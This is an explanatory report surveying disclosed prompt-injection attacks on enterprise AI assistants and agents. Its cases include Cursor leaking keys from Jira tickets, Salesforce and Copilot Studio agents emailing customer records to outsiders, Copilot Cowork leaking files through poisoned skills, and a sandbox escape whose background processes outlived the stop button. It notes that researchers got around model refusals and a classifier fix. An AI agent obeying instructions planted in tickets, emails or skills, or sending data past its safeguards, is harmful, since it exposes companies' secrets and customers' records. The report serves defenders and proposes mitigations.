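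Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, published in August, demonstrated one of them. Some companies receive support emails in Zendesk, which automatically copies them into Jira, so anyone who knows the support address can create a Jira ticket. In Zenity's test, a developer who had connected Cursor to Jira asked it for help with such a ticket. Cursor read the ticket, found a secret key in the company's code and sent the key out. It could send the key by commenting on the ticket or by requesting a web address that contained the key. The comment would be especially useful to an outsider if the company also copied Jira comments back to Zendesk.

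Cursor was in auto-run mode, in which it acts without asking for approval at each step. According to Zenity, this is a common choice because approving every step is exhausting. Cursor's model refused some of Zenity's attempts, but Zenity found ways around the refusals.

In another test, Zenity tried to obtain cloud credentials stored on the developer's computer, outside the project. It used dummy credentials and left auto-run off as a precaution. Cursor found the credentials and prepared to send them, then waited for approval. The approval step worked, but the reviewer was a researcher who knew what the ticket contained. A developer who had already approved many harmless steps might have checked this one less carefully.

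Zenity reported the problem to Cursor's developers on 27 June. Three days later they called it "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to MCP servers that read trusted content, and to list sensitive files that Cursor should ignore. Zenity also recommends such a list, but only as a best-effort measure. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter post about Zenity's conference talk that August, lists the report as closed and gives this advice as Cursor's response. Companies that use the same combination may still be exposed.

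The advice to read only trusted content is hard to follow with Jira, because a ticket list can mix colleagues' requests with strangers' emails. Zenity found hundreds of mailboxes that automatically open Jira tickets. A developer who thinks of Jira as internal may not know that the company's own mailbox does this.

Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) explains the leak by the same three conditions as Willison's trifecta and describes a gap in Snyk's own scanner. The scanner looked for dangerous combinations among the MCP servers a developer had installed, so it would have missed this case, where Cursor's ability to read files and make web requests was built in. Snyk extended the scanner to cover built-in tools. A company that reviews only the connectors it has approved could also overlook them.

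The September case, ForcedLeak, used Web-to-Lead, a sales enquiry form that many Salesforce customers put on their websites. Salesforce turns each submission into a record for the sales team. When an employee asked the Agentforce assistant about an enquiry, the assistant also read any instructions the sender had included. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026), which compares several disclosed attacks, lists Web-to-Lead as the entry point and an expired domain in Salesforce's content security policy as the route out for the data. Noma Security registered that domain before Salesforce corrected its list.

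| Case | Where the outsider wrote | What the assistant could open | How the data left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase, July 2025 | A support message stored in the database | The database, through a privileged role | A text field the outsider could read | Advice to use test data or read-only mode |
| Cursor, August 2025 | An email that became a Jira ticket | The developer's code and files | A ticket comment or a web request | Advice to connect only trusted sources |
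| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | A sales enquiry form | Customer records in Salesforce | An image from a lapsed domain that the policy still allowed | Corrected the list and added a control on addresses |

Of the three, only Salesforce made a repair, probably because its leak depended on an error it could correct. Supabase and Cursor would have had to remove something customers wanted. A company using either product has to set its own limits on what the assistant can open or send.

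An assistant with write access can also do harm without revealing anything in a reply. Zenity reported in the same talk that an attacker could use a public Salesforce form for support cases to make Salesforce's Einstein assistant change the email addresses in customer records, so that future correspondence would go to the attacker. Salesforce said its engineers already knew of the problem and were working on a fix, but gave no date.

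### ServiceNow: one agent asks another

A review of what an assistant can do may also miss the other agents it can call on. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni described this problem in ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use for IT support. Under the default settings AppOmni examined, ServiceNow's Now Assist agents in the same team could find one another and share work without further setup.

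AppOmni showed that a user with few privileges could leave instructions in the text of a ServiceNow ticket. When an employee asked a harmless agent to process the ticket, that agent passed the job to a more powerful one. The second agent had the employee's permissions, so it could copy restricted records or send email on the attacker's behalf. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on at the time.

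The attacker here had an account, as in the Slack AI leak. ServiceNow's response was similar to Slack's. It said the settings worked as intended and clarified its documentation. Agents are supposed to share work, and a company with dozens of them would not want to connect each pair by hand. But an administrator could reasonably approve an agent that only sorts tickets without realising that it can hand work to one that edits records.

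ServiceNow did not treat this as a flaw, so customers have to change the settings themselves, and those who have not may still be exposed. AppOmni advised companies to require human approval for powerful agents' actions and to put agents with different duties in separate teams. With separate teams, agents that only read and sort tickets cannot call on powerful ones. Companies can separate agents this way without waiting for a better model, but they must decide which team each new agent belongs in.

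### Two findings on Atlassian's Rovo

Cato attacked an outside AI program connected to Atlassian's products. Atlassian also has its own assistant, Rovo, which searches Jira, Confluence and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. Rovo is on by default for apps on Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. In August 2026 two security companies published findings about Rovo two days apart, and Atlassian had confirmed a fix for only one company's findings.

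Varonis named its finding RovoBlast. A link to Rovo could contain a question, which Rovo entered in its chat and ran when a signed-in user opened the link. An attacker could write the question and send the link to an employee. Varonis found no warning that the text came from a link and no request for confirmation.

*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, the public record of loacker's report, describes a demonstration in which Rovo found a private API key on a Confluence page and sent it to an outside server by requesting a URL that contained the key. The same method worked on data from Jira and connected SharePoint and Outlook accounts. Rovo used the employee's permissions, so it could leak anything the employee could open.

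In RovoBlast, the attacker's text arrived as the user's own message instead of in something Rovo had read, so the attack was not strictly indirect prompt injection. Better separation between instructions and data, which researchers hope will make models safer, would not have helped, because the model would have treated the text as a user's request and followed it. The fault, which Atlassian could repair, was in the software that accepted a link's contents as a request.

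The report reached Atlassian through Bugcrowd on 4 November 2025. Atlassian accepted it on 6 January 2026, paid $6,000, and deployed a fix on its own servers on 8 July. The process took eight months, even longer than for EchoLeak. Loacker confirmed that such links no longer ran an attacker's instructions.

The other finding concerned text hidden in material that Rovo reads. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported on 5 August that Rovo could leak data even after an administrator switched off web search for the whole organisation, because the switch did not remove the tool that opens web addresses. PromptArmor had told Atlassian on 23 May and received a case number two days later, but learned nothing more from two further messages. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmation of a fix on 8 August, so the flaw may still be open.

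Switching off web search may not stop the assistant from contacting outside websites, though an administrator could reasonably assume that it does. Snyk's scanner had a similar gap when it checked Cursor's connectors but not its built-in tools. To find out whether an assistant can send data out, a company has to check every tool that can make a request, whichever feature the tool belongs to. Until Atlassian confirms that the web-search switch prevents leaks, companies should assume that it only controls which sources the assistant uses.

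Varonis warned that companies cannot fully uninstall Rovo. But according to The Hacker News, administrators can block Rovo's features for individual apps, and a newer control on the Enterprise plan can also limit them by user group. If a company blocks Rovo only in its service desk, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as another Jira product on the same site has Rovo enabled.

Varonis advises companies to disconnect services that Rovo does not need, turn off browsing agents that nobody relies on, and keep legal, HR, finance and incident-response material out of its reach. This is probably the most useful advice in either report for security teams, because an employee's Rovo can leak only what that employee can open, and an incident responder can usually open a great deal. Neither report gave evidence that attackers had used these flaws against a real organisation.

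### How Atlassian separates replies from notes

If an assistant has to comment on tickets, the company needs to control which comments are public replies and which are internal notes. Atlassian's *Update comments restriction in Jira Service Management via REST API* explains that service-desk projects offer only those two choices. Other kinds of Jira project let staff restrict a comment to a particular group or role.

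Atlassian also provides separate interfaces for programs to add comments. The service desk interface has a `public` field, which a program sets to `true` for a reply the customer can see and `false` for an internal note. The ordinary Jira interface instead lets a program restrict a comment by group or role, and a connector built on it may have no way to create an internal note.

Customers ran into this problem with Atlassian's MCP server. *Claude MCP enhancement*, a customer's request on Atlassian's developer forum, reports that the server's comment tool used the ordinary interface. As a result, everything Claude wrote on a service-desk ticket appeared as a public reply, even when Claude had requested restricted visibility. Anyone who checked only Claude's request would have thought the comment was private.

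The limitation apparently lasted for at least a year after Cato's demonstration. In *Atlassian MCP connector with Claude*, Duong (2026) asked in June how to make Claude write internal notes. An experienced member of Atlassian's user community answered that the connector still did not seem to support them, and suggested that Claude draft the note and a person post it. Another user had the opposite problem. *MCP tool addCommentToJiraIssue cannot create or update public comments* describes a version of the tool that required a group or role, so it could not post unrestricted comments.

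These accounts come from customers, and Atlassian has continued to change its tools. Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated on 2 November 2026, sorts them into permission groups by purpose, such as reading, writing, searching and deleting. These groups help an administrator let an assistant read tickets without changing them. But the writing group doesn't specify who will see what the assistant writes, so an administrator who grants it still has to find out whether the customer will.

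The tool catalogue can also grow after an administrator has reviewed it. Atlassian's server shows an AI program a small set of main tools and lets it discover others as needed, so Atlassian can add tools without asking customers to reconnect. In early 2026 it added tools for on-call schedules and alerts (Sharma, *The Atlassian Rovo MCP Server now includes JSM tools!*). An assistant with these tools can look up who is on duty and create, acknowledge or resolve alerts. This is convenient for a security team, but an assistant that also reads customers' tickets could be tricked into revealing the schedules or tampering with the alerts.

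Telling the model to keep its comments internal is not a reliable control. In *How can I get a Rovo Agent to only add internal comments*, Murphy (2025) reported that several written rules for a Rovo agent, including one never to add a public comment, did not work. However well the agent understood the rules, it could not have followed them without a tool that creates internal notes. If a model can choose between internal and public comments, an injected instruction may change its choice.

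### One setting on a security ticket

Suppose a payroll company's customer opens a ticket about an unexpected login warning. The company's security team is already investigating an intruder, and its assistant reads the ticket, the related alerts and the incident file. The assistant then writes a comment for the analyst on duty:

> The intruder has been using two of our support accounts since Tuesday. We will disable both at 18:00. So far the intruder seems unaware that we have found the second account.

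The analyst and other staff can read this comment if the connector sends it with `public` set to `false`. Setting `public` to `true` also makes the comment appear in the customer portal, and Jira typically emails it to the customer. The assistant reads the same files, writes the same words and has the same permissions in both cases.

Even if the customer is honest, the login warning suggests that someone else may be reading the customer's email, and that person would learn from the reply how long the second account will keep working. The intruder could also have opened the ticket, and might have included instructions for the company's assistant to report everything known about the incident. The assistant would then do so.

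The leak can happen without an attacker, because a connector that can post only public replies would send the comment to the customer anyway. An internal note is therefore the safer default. If replies are public by default, a developer who forgets the setting sends the incident notes to the customer. With internal notes as the default, the same mistake keeps a reply meant for the customer inside the company, and somebody eventually notices that the customer is still waiting.

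The protection is strongest when the model cannot change the setting. A developer can give the assistant one tool for internal notes, with `public` fixed at `false` in the connector's code, and a separate tool for public replies that requires a person's approval. An injected instruction may still affect what the assistant writes, but it cannot make an internal note public. Companies whose agents answer customers on their own give up the approval step.

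An internal note can still reach outsiders later. If the company copies comments to another ticketing system, as in Zenity's example, the copy may not keep the restriction. In Atlassian's self-hosted edition, moving a ticket from a service desk to another type of project removes the restriction from all its comments by default. Restricting comments also doesn't stop an assistant that can open web addresses from sending the same incident notes out that way.

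An administrator can check the setting in a few minutes with a test ticket opened from a personal email address. The administrator asks the assistant to add an internal note containing a harmless phrase, then looks for the phrase in the customer portal and the personal inbox. If the phrase appears in either, the assistant should not have access to incident data. The test is worth repeating when Atlassian or the maker of the connector changes the comment tool.

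## Automated replies to senders and to people who report phishing

An agent that answers incoming email gives an attacker the simplest way to get data out. The attacker emails the agent, which looks up the information it needs and sends it back in a reply. Leaks through support tickets work in much the same way, but email needs no portal. Filters on links and images don't help in either case, because the data is in the text of the reply.

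The company's own mail system delivers the automated reply, and its logs normally show who received the message and when. This helps an investigator a little, since ShadowLeak left no trace on the company's network.

### A customer-service agent that wrote to the wrong person

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey & Co had built in Copilot Studio. According to Zenity Labs, the agent monitors an inbox where customers send consulting requests. It looks up the customer's earlier projects, chooses the best consultant for the job and emails that consultant the request with the relevant background.

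Zenity built and attacked a simplified copy of this agent. The copy had a file of about ten rows on customer accounts and a connection to Salesforce, which took the place of McKinsey's customer databases. Zenity wrote to the agent as any stranger could, and first got it to reveal its tools and the names of its data sources. Zenity then emailed it instructions to read the file, and within seconds the agent emailed back all of it. After another email, the agent searched Salesforce and replied with dozens of full customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Zenity Labs estimated that an agent like this could send about 100 rows of a larger file at a time.

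The arrival of the email was enough to start the agent, and no employee took part. EchoLeak, by contrast, worked only after someone asked Copilot a suitable question.

Zenity says McKinsey's agent was supposed to write to a consultant and had no reason to email the customer. The copy of this agent leaked data because the model could choose the recipient. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* instead describes the original as an agent that answers customers' questions. That kind would be even easier to exploit, since its replies already go to whoever wrote in.

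Zenity published the demonstration on 7 July 2025, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025). Zenity now lists it under AgentFlayer, the name it also used for the Cursor attack. The reviewer at Office 365 for IT Pros instinctively distrusts security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate, but found this one "sobering reading" for anyone planning to introduce Copilot agents. The demonstration exposed a design weakness but did not show that anyone had taken data from McKinsey.

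### A repair that blocked the email's wording

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft reproduced it by 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day, Zenity found that its emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The fix took two months, compared with about five for EchoLeak, which Microsoft was working on at the same time.

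Microsoft did not explain the fix. Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, which recognised the injected instructions and stopped the email from reaching the agent. Zenity objected that this blocked its particular emails but left the weakness in place, because an attacker can phrase the same request in many other ways. It compared the fix to adding one more sample to a list of known malware.

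The comparison is a little unfair because a classifier, unlike a list, may also stop messages that only resemble the examples it was given. Zenity also gave no example of a new email that got through. But the objection holds for any email the classifier misses, since, as far as Zenity could tell, the agent could still search the customer records and write to any address.

Zenity advises companies to specify which senders can start an agent. That suits an agent that serves only staff or a few known suppliers, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers.

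### 2026: a form in, an email out

On 24 November 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix, Capsule Security reported another leak in Copilot Studio, which it named ShareLeak. An outsider typed instructions into a public form built with SharePoint. When a Copilot Studio agent processed the submission, it followed the instructions and emailed private data to the outsider. CSO Online (2026) listed customer records, sales leads and free-text business notes among the data at risk.

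Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and records that an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user. It lists no known exploitation.

VentureBeat (2026) reported that in Capsule's tests, a safety check flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still leaked. This supports Zenity's objection, since the outcome depended on what the agent could still do after the warning. Claw Times made the stronger claim that Microsoft's January patch had not fully stopped the leak, but the flagged request VentureBeat described does not establish that.

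Capsule found a similar leak, called PipeLeak, in Salesforce's Agentforce. Like ForcedLeak in 2025, it began with a public form for sales enquiries. Salesforce first said the problem was specific to one configuration. It later said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required a person's confirmation by default before an agent sends email, Claw Times reported. This can stop a leak by email, which Salesforce's repairs after ForcedLeak could not do because they dealt with web addresses. However, a company that wants its enquiries answered overnight will be tempted to switch confirmation off.

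In February 2026, Microsoft included agents that could leak data by email in a list of ten misconfigurations it often sees (Microsoft, 2026). It said people add an email action for testing or notifications and never restrict the recipient. Microsoft published one search that finds agents whose email goes outside the company and another that finds agents whose model fills in the address and text itself. A published copy of the second search recommends fixing the recipient's address where possible. Restricting the agent's email to McKinsey's consultants would have prevented Zenity's leak, but this kind of restriction can't protect an agent whose job is to answer strangers.

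For that kind of agent, Microsoft relies on checking each step as it happens. In its hypothetical example, a finance agent records invoices from a shared mailbox, answers questions from a policy file and sends each sender a confirmation. An attacker's invoice contains instructions to search for unrelated sensitive information and email it back. Before the agent runs the search, Copilot Studio sends the planned query and details of the email that prompted it to Microsoft Defender, the company's security software. Defender notifies the security team and blocks the search, so the agent has nothing sensitive to send. This is better than judging the email alone, because Defender can compare the agent's next action with its purpose. But Microsoft gives no figures for how often the check catches an attack or stops legitimate work.

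A company can also restrict the agent to the sender's own records, so an attacker would receive only their own file. Tenable (2025) showed a Copilot Studio booking agent without that limit disclosing other customers' card details in a chat.

The limit works only if the company knows who the sender is. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) described new research by Inti De Ceukelaire, who found the Ticket Trick flaw in 2017. De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in rewards for flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some chatbots accepted a forged sender address as proof that a request came from a real customer. Some also offered to email a transcript of the chat, and De Ceukelaire used this to make a company send someone else a phishing message from the company's own address. The transcript attack sent the attacker's text to a victim rather than leaking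 data, but an agent that accepts a forged address may also look up the real customer's records.

### How Microsoft answers an employee who reports phishing

Many security teams run a mailbox for suspicious messages that employees report. Someone has to read each one and decide whether it is dangerous, and should ideally tell the employee. Much of this work is repetitive, so vendors have automated it.

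In Microsoft's version, when an employee reports a message in Outlook, the report creates an alert that starts the Phishing Triage Agent. Microsoft made the agent generally available in November 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and has since renamed it the Security Alert Triage Agent. The agent has permission to read the contents of emails and details such as sender and recipients. It closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves those it judges to be real threats open for an analyst.

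The agent explains each verdict in the incident record in Defender, where only people with at least the agent's own permissions can view the explanation. The permissions that Microsoft lists for the agent let it manage alerts and read security data and email, but not send mail. An injected instruction in a reported message might still produce a wrong verdict, which is serious, but under the documented design it could not make the agent email an outsider.

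If an administrator turns on result notices, Defender separately emails the employee after its automated investigation of the message. Microsoft offers three versions of the notice, for phishing or malware, spam, and no threat found. Each uses a fixed template, but administrators can write the text for each result and a shared footer. An analyst can also choose a verdict manually and send a notice from the same template. Microsoft's *MC1387578* announced a 2026 change that shows the default text in the employee's language and leaves customised text unchanged.

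A language model writes none of this text, so an instruction hidden in the reported email can't add a sentence to the notice. At most, it might affect which version is sent. Microsoft bases the notice on the automated investigation's verdict, and neither its guide to the agent nor its guide to the notices describes a way for the agent's written explanation to reach the employee.

The notice still reveals the verdict, which would interest an intruder who controls the employee's mailbox. Microsoft limits this somewhat by delaying some notices. When the investigation finds malware or identifies a message as phishing with high confidence, Microsoft holds back the notice until someone has approved the message's removal or dealt with it another way, so the intruder would learn about the discovery only after the cleanup. Companies can also leave these emails switched off, as the Australian Signals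 Directorate's *User reported settings* does in a model configuration for Australian government bodies.

### A reply that a model writes

Abnormal Security, now called Abnormal AI, sells a product that uses a language model to reply to employees who report suspicious emails. Abnormal Security's *AI Security Mailbox* (2024) describes the process. An employee sends a suspicious message to their employer's phishing mailbox. The product extracts the original email, compares it with the usual behaviour of the employee and the organisation, and classifies it as safe, spam, malicious or part of a training exercise. If it is spam or malicious, the product removes related emails from colleagues' mailboxes. The language model then writes an explanation, which the product emails to the employee. The model also answers any questions the employee sends in reply.

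The model's input contains the reported email, so it includes text an attacker may have written. It also contains the verdict, an outline for the answer, general security advice and any instructions from the customer's security team. For a follow-up question, the product adds the whole email thread.

That is far less than Zenity's agent could open. Abnormal does not list other employees' mail or the incident file among the contents of the input, and the model can't leak them if it doesn't receive them. But customers have used their instructions to supply internal details, including help-desk numbers, rules on password length and the name of the software employees use to sign in, all of which would help someone impersonate the IT department. The verdict can also reveal who a company does business with. An illustration on Abnormal AI's website shows the product telling an employee that the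 sender of a reported email is "a legitimate vendor contact", which would be useful to a fraudster who wanted to pose as a supplier.

Abnormal checks each answer for unsafe links and withholds any answer in which it finds one. This protects the employee from dangerous links that the model copies from the phishing email, but the check does not catch private information written in plain sentences. Abnormal also had its own staff attack the product as a test, but it published no results. Customers can choose a fixed template instead of the model.

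| System | What starts it | Who writes the text | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's customer-service agent | Any email to its inbox | The model | Any address the model chooses |
| Microsoft's triage agent | An alert about a reported email | The model, in the incident record | Analysts with at least the agent's permissions |
| Microsoft's result notice | The verdict of an automated investigation or an administrator | Microsoft or the company's administrators, in advance | The employee who reported the email |
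| Abnormal's AI Security Mailbox | A report from an employee | A model, or a template if the customer prefers | The person who reported the email |

### Where an outsider could receive the answer

None of the sources consulted describes a phishing-triage agent that leaked data in a reply. The risk is inferred from the customer-service case, where an agent also read email from strangers and could send email. How far this applies to a particular product depends on what the model can read and who can receive its answer.

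The most direct way for an outsider to receive the automated answer would be to report an email themselves. Microsoft's Report button is for a company's own Outlook users. Abnormal's product can also take reports from an "abuse mailbox", which is often an address where anyone can complain about fraudulent email sent in the company's name. If the product answers everyone who writes there, an attacker can report their own phishing email and read the response. Abnormal's published descriptions cover reports from employees and do not explain what happens when an outsider reports an email.

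Forging an employee's address is less useful to an attacker if the product sends its answer to the address the company has on record for that employee. The real employee then gets a reply about a message they never reported. An intruder who has taken over the employee's mailbox is a bigger problem, because they can send the report from a genuine account and read the answer. If a model writes the answers, the intruder can also ask follow-up questions.

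A reported email also contains the suspicious sender's address. If fixed software addresses the product's replies, it can ignore that address. If the model fills in the recipient, as in Zenity's test, it may write to the attacker instead of the employee. Copied recipients create a similar problem without any attack. An employee who forwards a strange invoice to the security team might copy the supplier to ask whether it is genuine, and an agent that replies to everyone would also send the supplier its assessment. Abnormal does not say how its product treats copied recipients.

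The content of the answer then determines the damage. Suppose three employees at an insurance company have entered their passwords on a fake login page, and a fourth reports the email. A template would say that the message was phishing and thank the employee. A model that could read the case file might try to be more helpful:

> You were right to report this. The same email reached 40 people in claims, and three of them entered their passwords. We are resetting those accounts this afternoon.

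The employee might appreciate the detail, but an intruder reading the same mailbox would learn that the stolen passwords still work and roughly when they will stop.

Neither Microsoft nor Abnormal documents a reply that draws on a case file like this. But a security team could build an agent that reads the phishing mailbox and current incident records and answers by email. It would work like Zenity's customer-service agent, with access to incident data instead of customer records. The team can still automate replies by having the model choose only a verdict, while ordinary software selects a prewritten message and sends it to the employee's address in the company directory.

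## 2026: repaired assistants leak again

By the end of 2025 Microsoft had repaired Bing Chat's image leak, Copilot's link leak and EchoLeak, the email attack that needed no click. Its assistants had also gained the ability to write files, run code, follow saved procedures and send messages for a user. In 2026 researchers used these abilities to extract data, and also found new leaks through displayed images, which Microsoft had been restricting since 2023.

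### Copilot Cowork and the message to oneself

Copilot Cowork is an agent for longer office tasks in Microsoft 365, such as reviewing a week's work or checking a contract against a proposal. It has the user's permissions and can read almost anything the user can. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes how the agent leaked files through messages it sent to its own user.

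According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*, Cowork asks for approval before a sensitive action such as sending an email or posting in Teams, and it shows a risk level for the more dangerous ones. PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages without asking for approval when the recipient was the user, and that users had no setting to change this.

The exception for messages to oneself made it possible to leak data to outsiders. When the user opened such a message in Outlook or Teams, the program could load images from outside servers, which received whatever the image addresses contained. The exception looks reasonable because Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* lists "actions involving other people" among those that need approval, and a message to oneself has no other recipient.

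In the demonstration, the user uploaded a skill they had found online to Cowork. A skill is a file of saved instructions for a recurring job, and an attacker had added instructions to this one. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, Cowork opened the skill and followed the attacker's instructions. It looked for the user's recent files, which included financial and personal data, and obtained download links that worked for anyone who had them. It put those links into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, the images loaded and the attacker's server received the links.

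In earlier image leaks, the stolen text had to fit in the image's address. Here the address contained only a link, which the attacker could use to download a whole spreadsheet.

The user had little chance of noticing. The attacker's text took up five of the skill's 81 lines, and those five were about as long as the others. Cowork's activity log listed the Teams message as a step but did not show its contents, even when the user clicked on the step. The leak was zero-click once the skill was in place, because opening one's own messages is ordinary use.

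PromptArmor says that users commonly upload skills they find online, and that the instructions could just as easily have come from a web page or a connected MCP server. Administrators have limited oversight of skills because Cowork loads them automatically from a folder in each user's OneDrive.

### A stronger model leaked more files

PromptArmor ran the whole attack five times, and it worked every time. Five trials are too few to measure the success rate precisely, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about once in 20 such tests. But the rate was high enough to be useful to an attacker. The wording of the user's request made no difference as long as Cowork used the skill.

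Cowork's automatic setting chose between two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor repeated the attack with Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two, using the same injected text. Opus leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly, as an honest user would have wanted in a weekly review. It leaked the documents the automatic setting had found, plus every document from that week's earlier Cowork sessions.

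People are also likely to schedule a weekly review. Cowork would then repeat the leak with new documents each week, with no one there to stop it. Microsoft says that Copilot may ask during setup for the approvals a recurring task needs, so that the task can run unattended. The user may therefore approve a message before Cowork has written it or read the files that will influence it.

### What Microsoft repaired in Cowork

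PromptArmor reported the message leak as a design risk in Cowork because no single component was faulty. Its report mentions no response from Microsoft and no fix, so the leak may still be possible. Willison (2026) wrote that stopping attackers from getting data out remained the biggest challenge in designing agents.

Customers can reduce the damage by limiting what each employee can open, because Cowork can open whatever the employee can. They can also set SharePoint's `BlockDownloadPolicy` for a whole site or for files with a particular sensitivity label, which stops users, and therefore Cowork, from getting download links. But users can then view the files only in a browser, and cannot download, print or sync them or open them in Word or Excel. Few companies would accept that for all their documents, though it may be acceptable for a site of incident files. The setting also does not stop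 messages from loading images.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox* reports a more conventional flaw in the sandbox, the closed environment where Cowork runs code. The sandbox is meant to block contact with untrusted servers, but code in an uploaded skill got around the block. An attacker could then send commands to the sandbox and receive the user's emails, files and chat history. Clicking the stop button did not end the attack, because background programs kept running.

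PromptArmor reported this flaw on 24 June, and Microsoft confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with it. Microsoft could close this gap in the sandbox without removing anything customers had a reason to want. Users would notice a change to the rule on messages to oneself more, because they would have to approve every reminder or summary that Cowork sent them.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

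In June 2026 Varonis disclosed a leak in Copilot's enterprise search, which looks through an employee's mail, calendar and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and one-time login codes among the data an attacker could steal. Rehberger had made Copilot leak similar codes in 2024.

The attack began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. Phishing filters were unlikely to flag the link, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The employee did not have to type anything, enter a password or click again.

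Varonis combined three weaknesses. First, Copilot followed the attacker's instructions and wrote private data into an image address. Second, a timing fault in the display let the browser request the image. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* calls this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of two steps finishes first. Such a fault can let a browser act on part of an answer before a safeguard has dealt with it. Third, a Bing image service forwarded the browser's request to the attacker's server.

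EchoLeak had used a Teams service in the same way to get past Microsoft's content security policy. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) describes the timing fault and the forwarding as classic web flaws, which developers know how to repair. The prompt injection was the new part of the attack and the hardest to repair.

Microsoft issued its patch a few days before Varonis published the details on 15 June. In *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*, McCann (2026) asked whether the patch had left the underlying risk unresolved. ReLeak would again use Bing to forward stolen data.

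### "Critical", 6.5 and 7.5

Reports disagreed about how serious SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) was. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft marked the flaw as critical but scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights instead attributes the word "critical" to Varonis. Both attributions may be right, since Taler also calls the flaw critical.

Microsoft bases a flaw's severity label on its own judgement of the possible harm, while the numerical score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that many organisations use. On the CVSS scale, 6.5 is "medium", 7.5 is "high" and "critical" starts at 9.0. A vendor can therefore call a flaw critical but give it a medium score.

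The click probably explains the difference between the two scores. Expert Insights reports that Microsoft scored the flaw lower because the victim had to do something. CVSS version 3.1 adds one figure for impact to another for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. Consider a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account, and that exposes a lot of confidential data but changes nothing:

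- If the victim need do nothing, the formula adds about 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for ease of attack, which gives 7.5.
- If the victim has to act, the second figure falls to about 2.8, and the formula rounds the total up to 6.5.

These match the two published scores, so the government database may not have accounted for the click. If so, Microsoft's score is more accurate, because the attack failed unless someone clicked. But 6.5 understates the danger to a large company, where an attacker can send the link to thousands of employees and needs only one to trust the Microsoft address and click.

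TechRadar reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", which matches neither score. A security team that repairs flaws in order of severity would have placed SearchLeak near the top of its list or in the middle, depending on which article it read. The discrepancy mattered little because Microsoft had already patched the flaw.

### Reprompt, CoSnitch and CVE-2026-24299

Researchers found other leaks in Microsoft's assistants that year. January's Reprompt attack also began with one click, and the attacker could then keep control indefinitely, according to HackingPassion. The site added that Microsoft had just made Anthropic's Claude models the default in Copilot for most business customers, and that Claude had blocked attacks that Copilot had not. Four months later, the two Claude models in Cowork did not block PromptArmor's attack, although it was of a different kind.

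CoSnitch affected only the consumer version of Copilot, where one click on a link could leak data from a connected Gmail, Google Drive or Calendar account. As in RovoBlast, opening the link made the assistant run a request that the attacker had written. Breached.company reported no known exploitation. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Varonis found the flaws partly by asking Copilot about itself. The United Nations University (UNU) was most worried that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, where they remained after a change of password or device until the user reset the memory. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026.

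Rehberger found another flaw, CVE-2026-24299.

### ReLeak: one unread email and three exits

On 3 December 2026, Cato Networks published ReLeak, a set of three zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The same team had found EchoLeak while at Aim Security, which Cato bought in September 2025. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made" since then.

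Like EchoLeak, all three leaks began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved when an employee asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the attacks. The attacks differed in how the data left the company.

Copilot wrote private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's Bing servers passed the request to the attacker. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) compares this with SearchLeak, which used a similar route but required a click. Microsoft had patched SearchLeak in June, yet Cato could still use Bing to forward data when it tested Copilot that summer. The patch may have fixed the link or the timing fault but not the forwarding, or Cato may have found another way to use the forwarding.

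Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in OneDrive or SharePoint. In one attack, it added a link containing confidential data to such a file. Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the stored file in the background, so the employee did not have to open the file. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests arrived between one and eight minutes after the chat had ended.

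This works like a link preview in Slack, except that nobody posted a message. For example, an analyst might have asked Copilot to turn notes on a phishing campaign into a Word report while an email from the attackers was still in the mailbox. Copilot could have written a good report with a link containing the names of the compromised accounts. A Microsoft server would then have sent those names to the attackers five minutes later, even if the analyst had closed the laptop.

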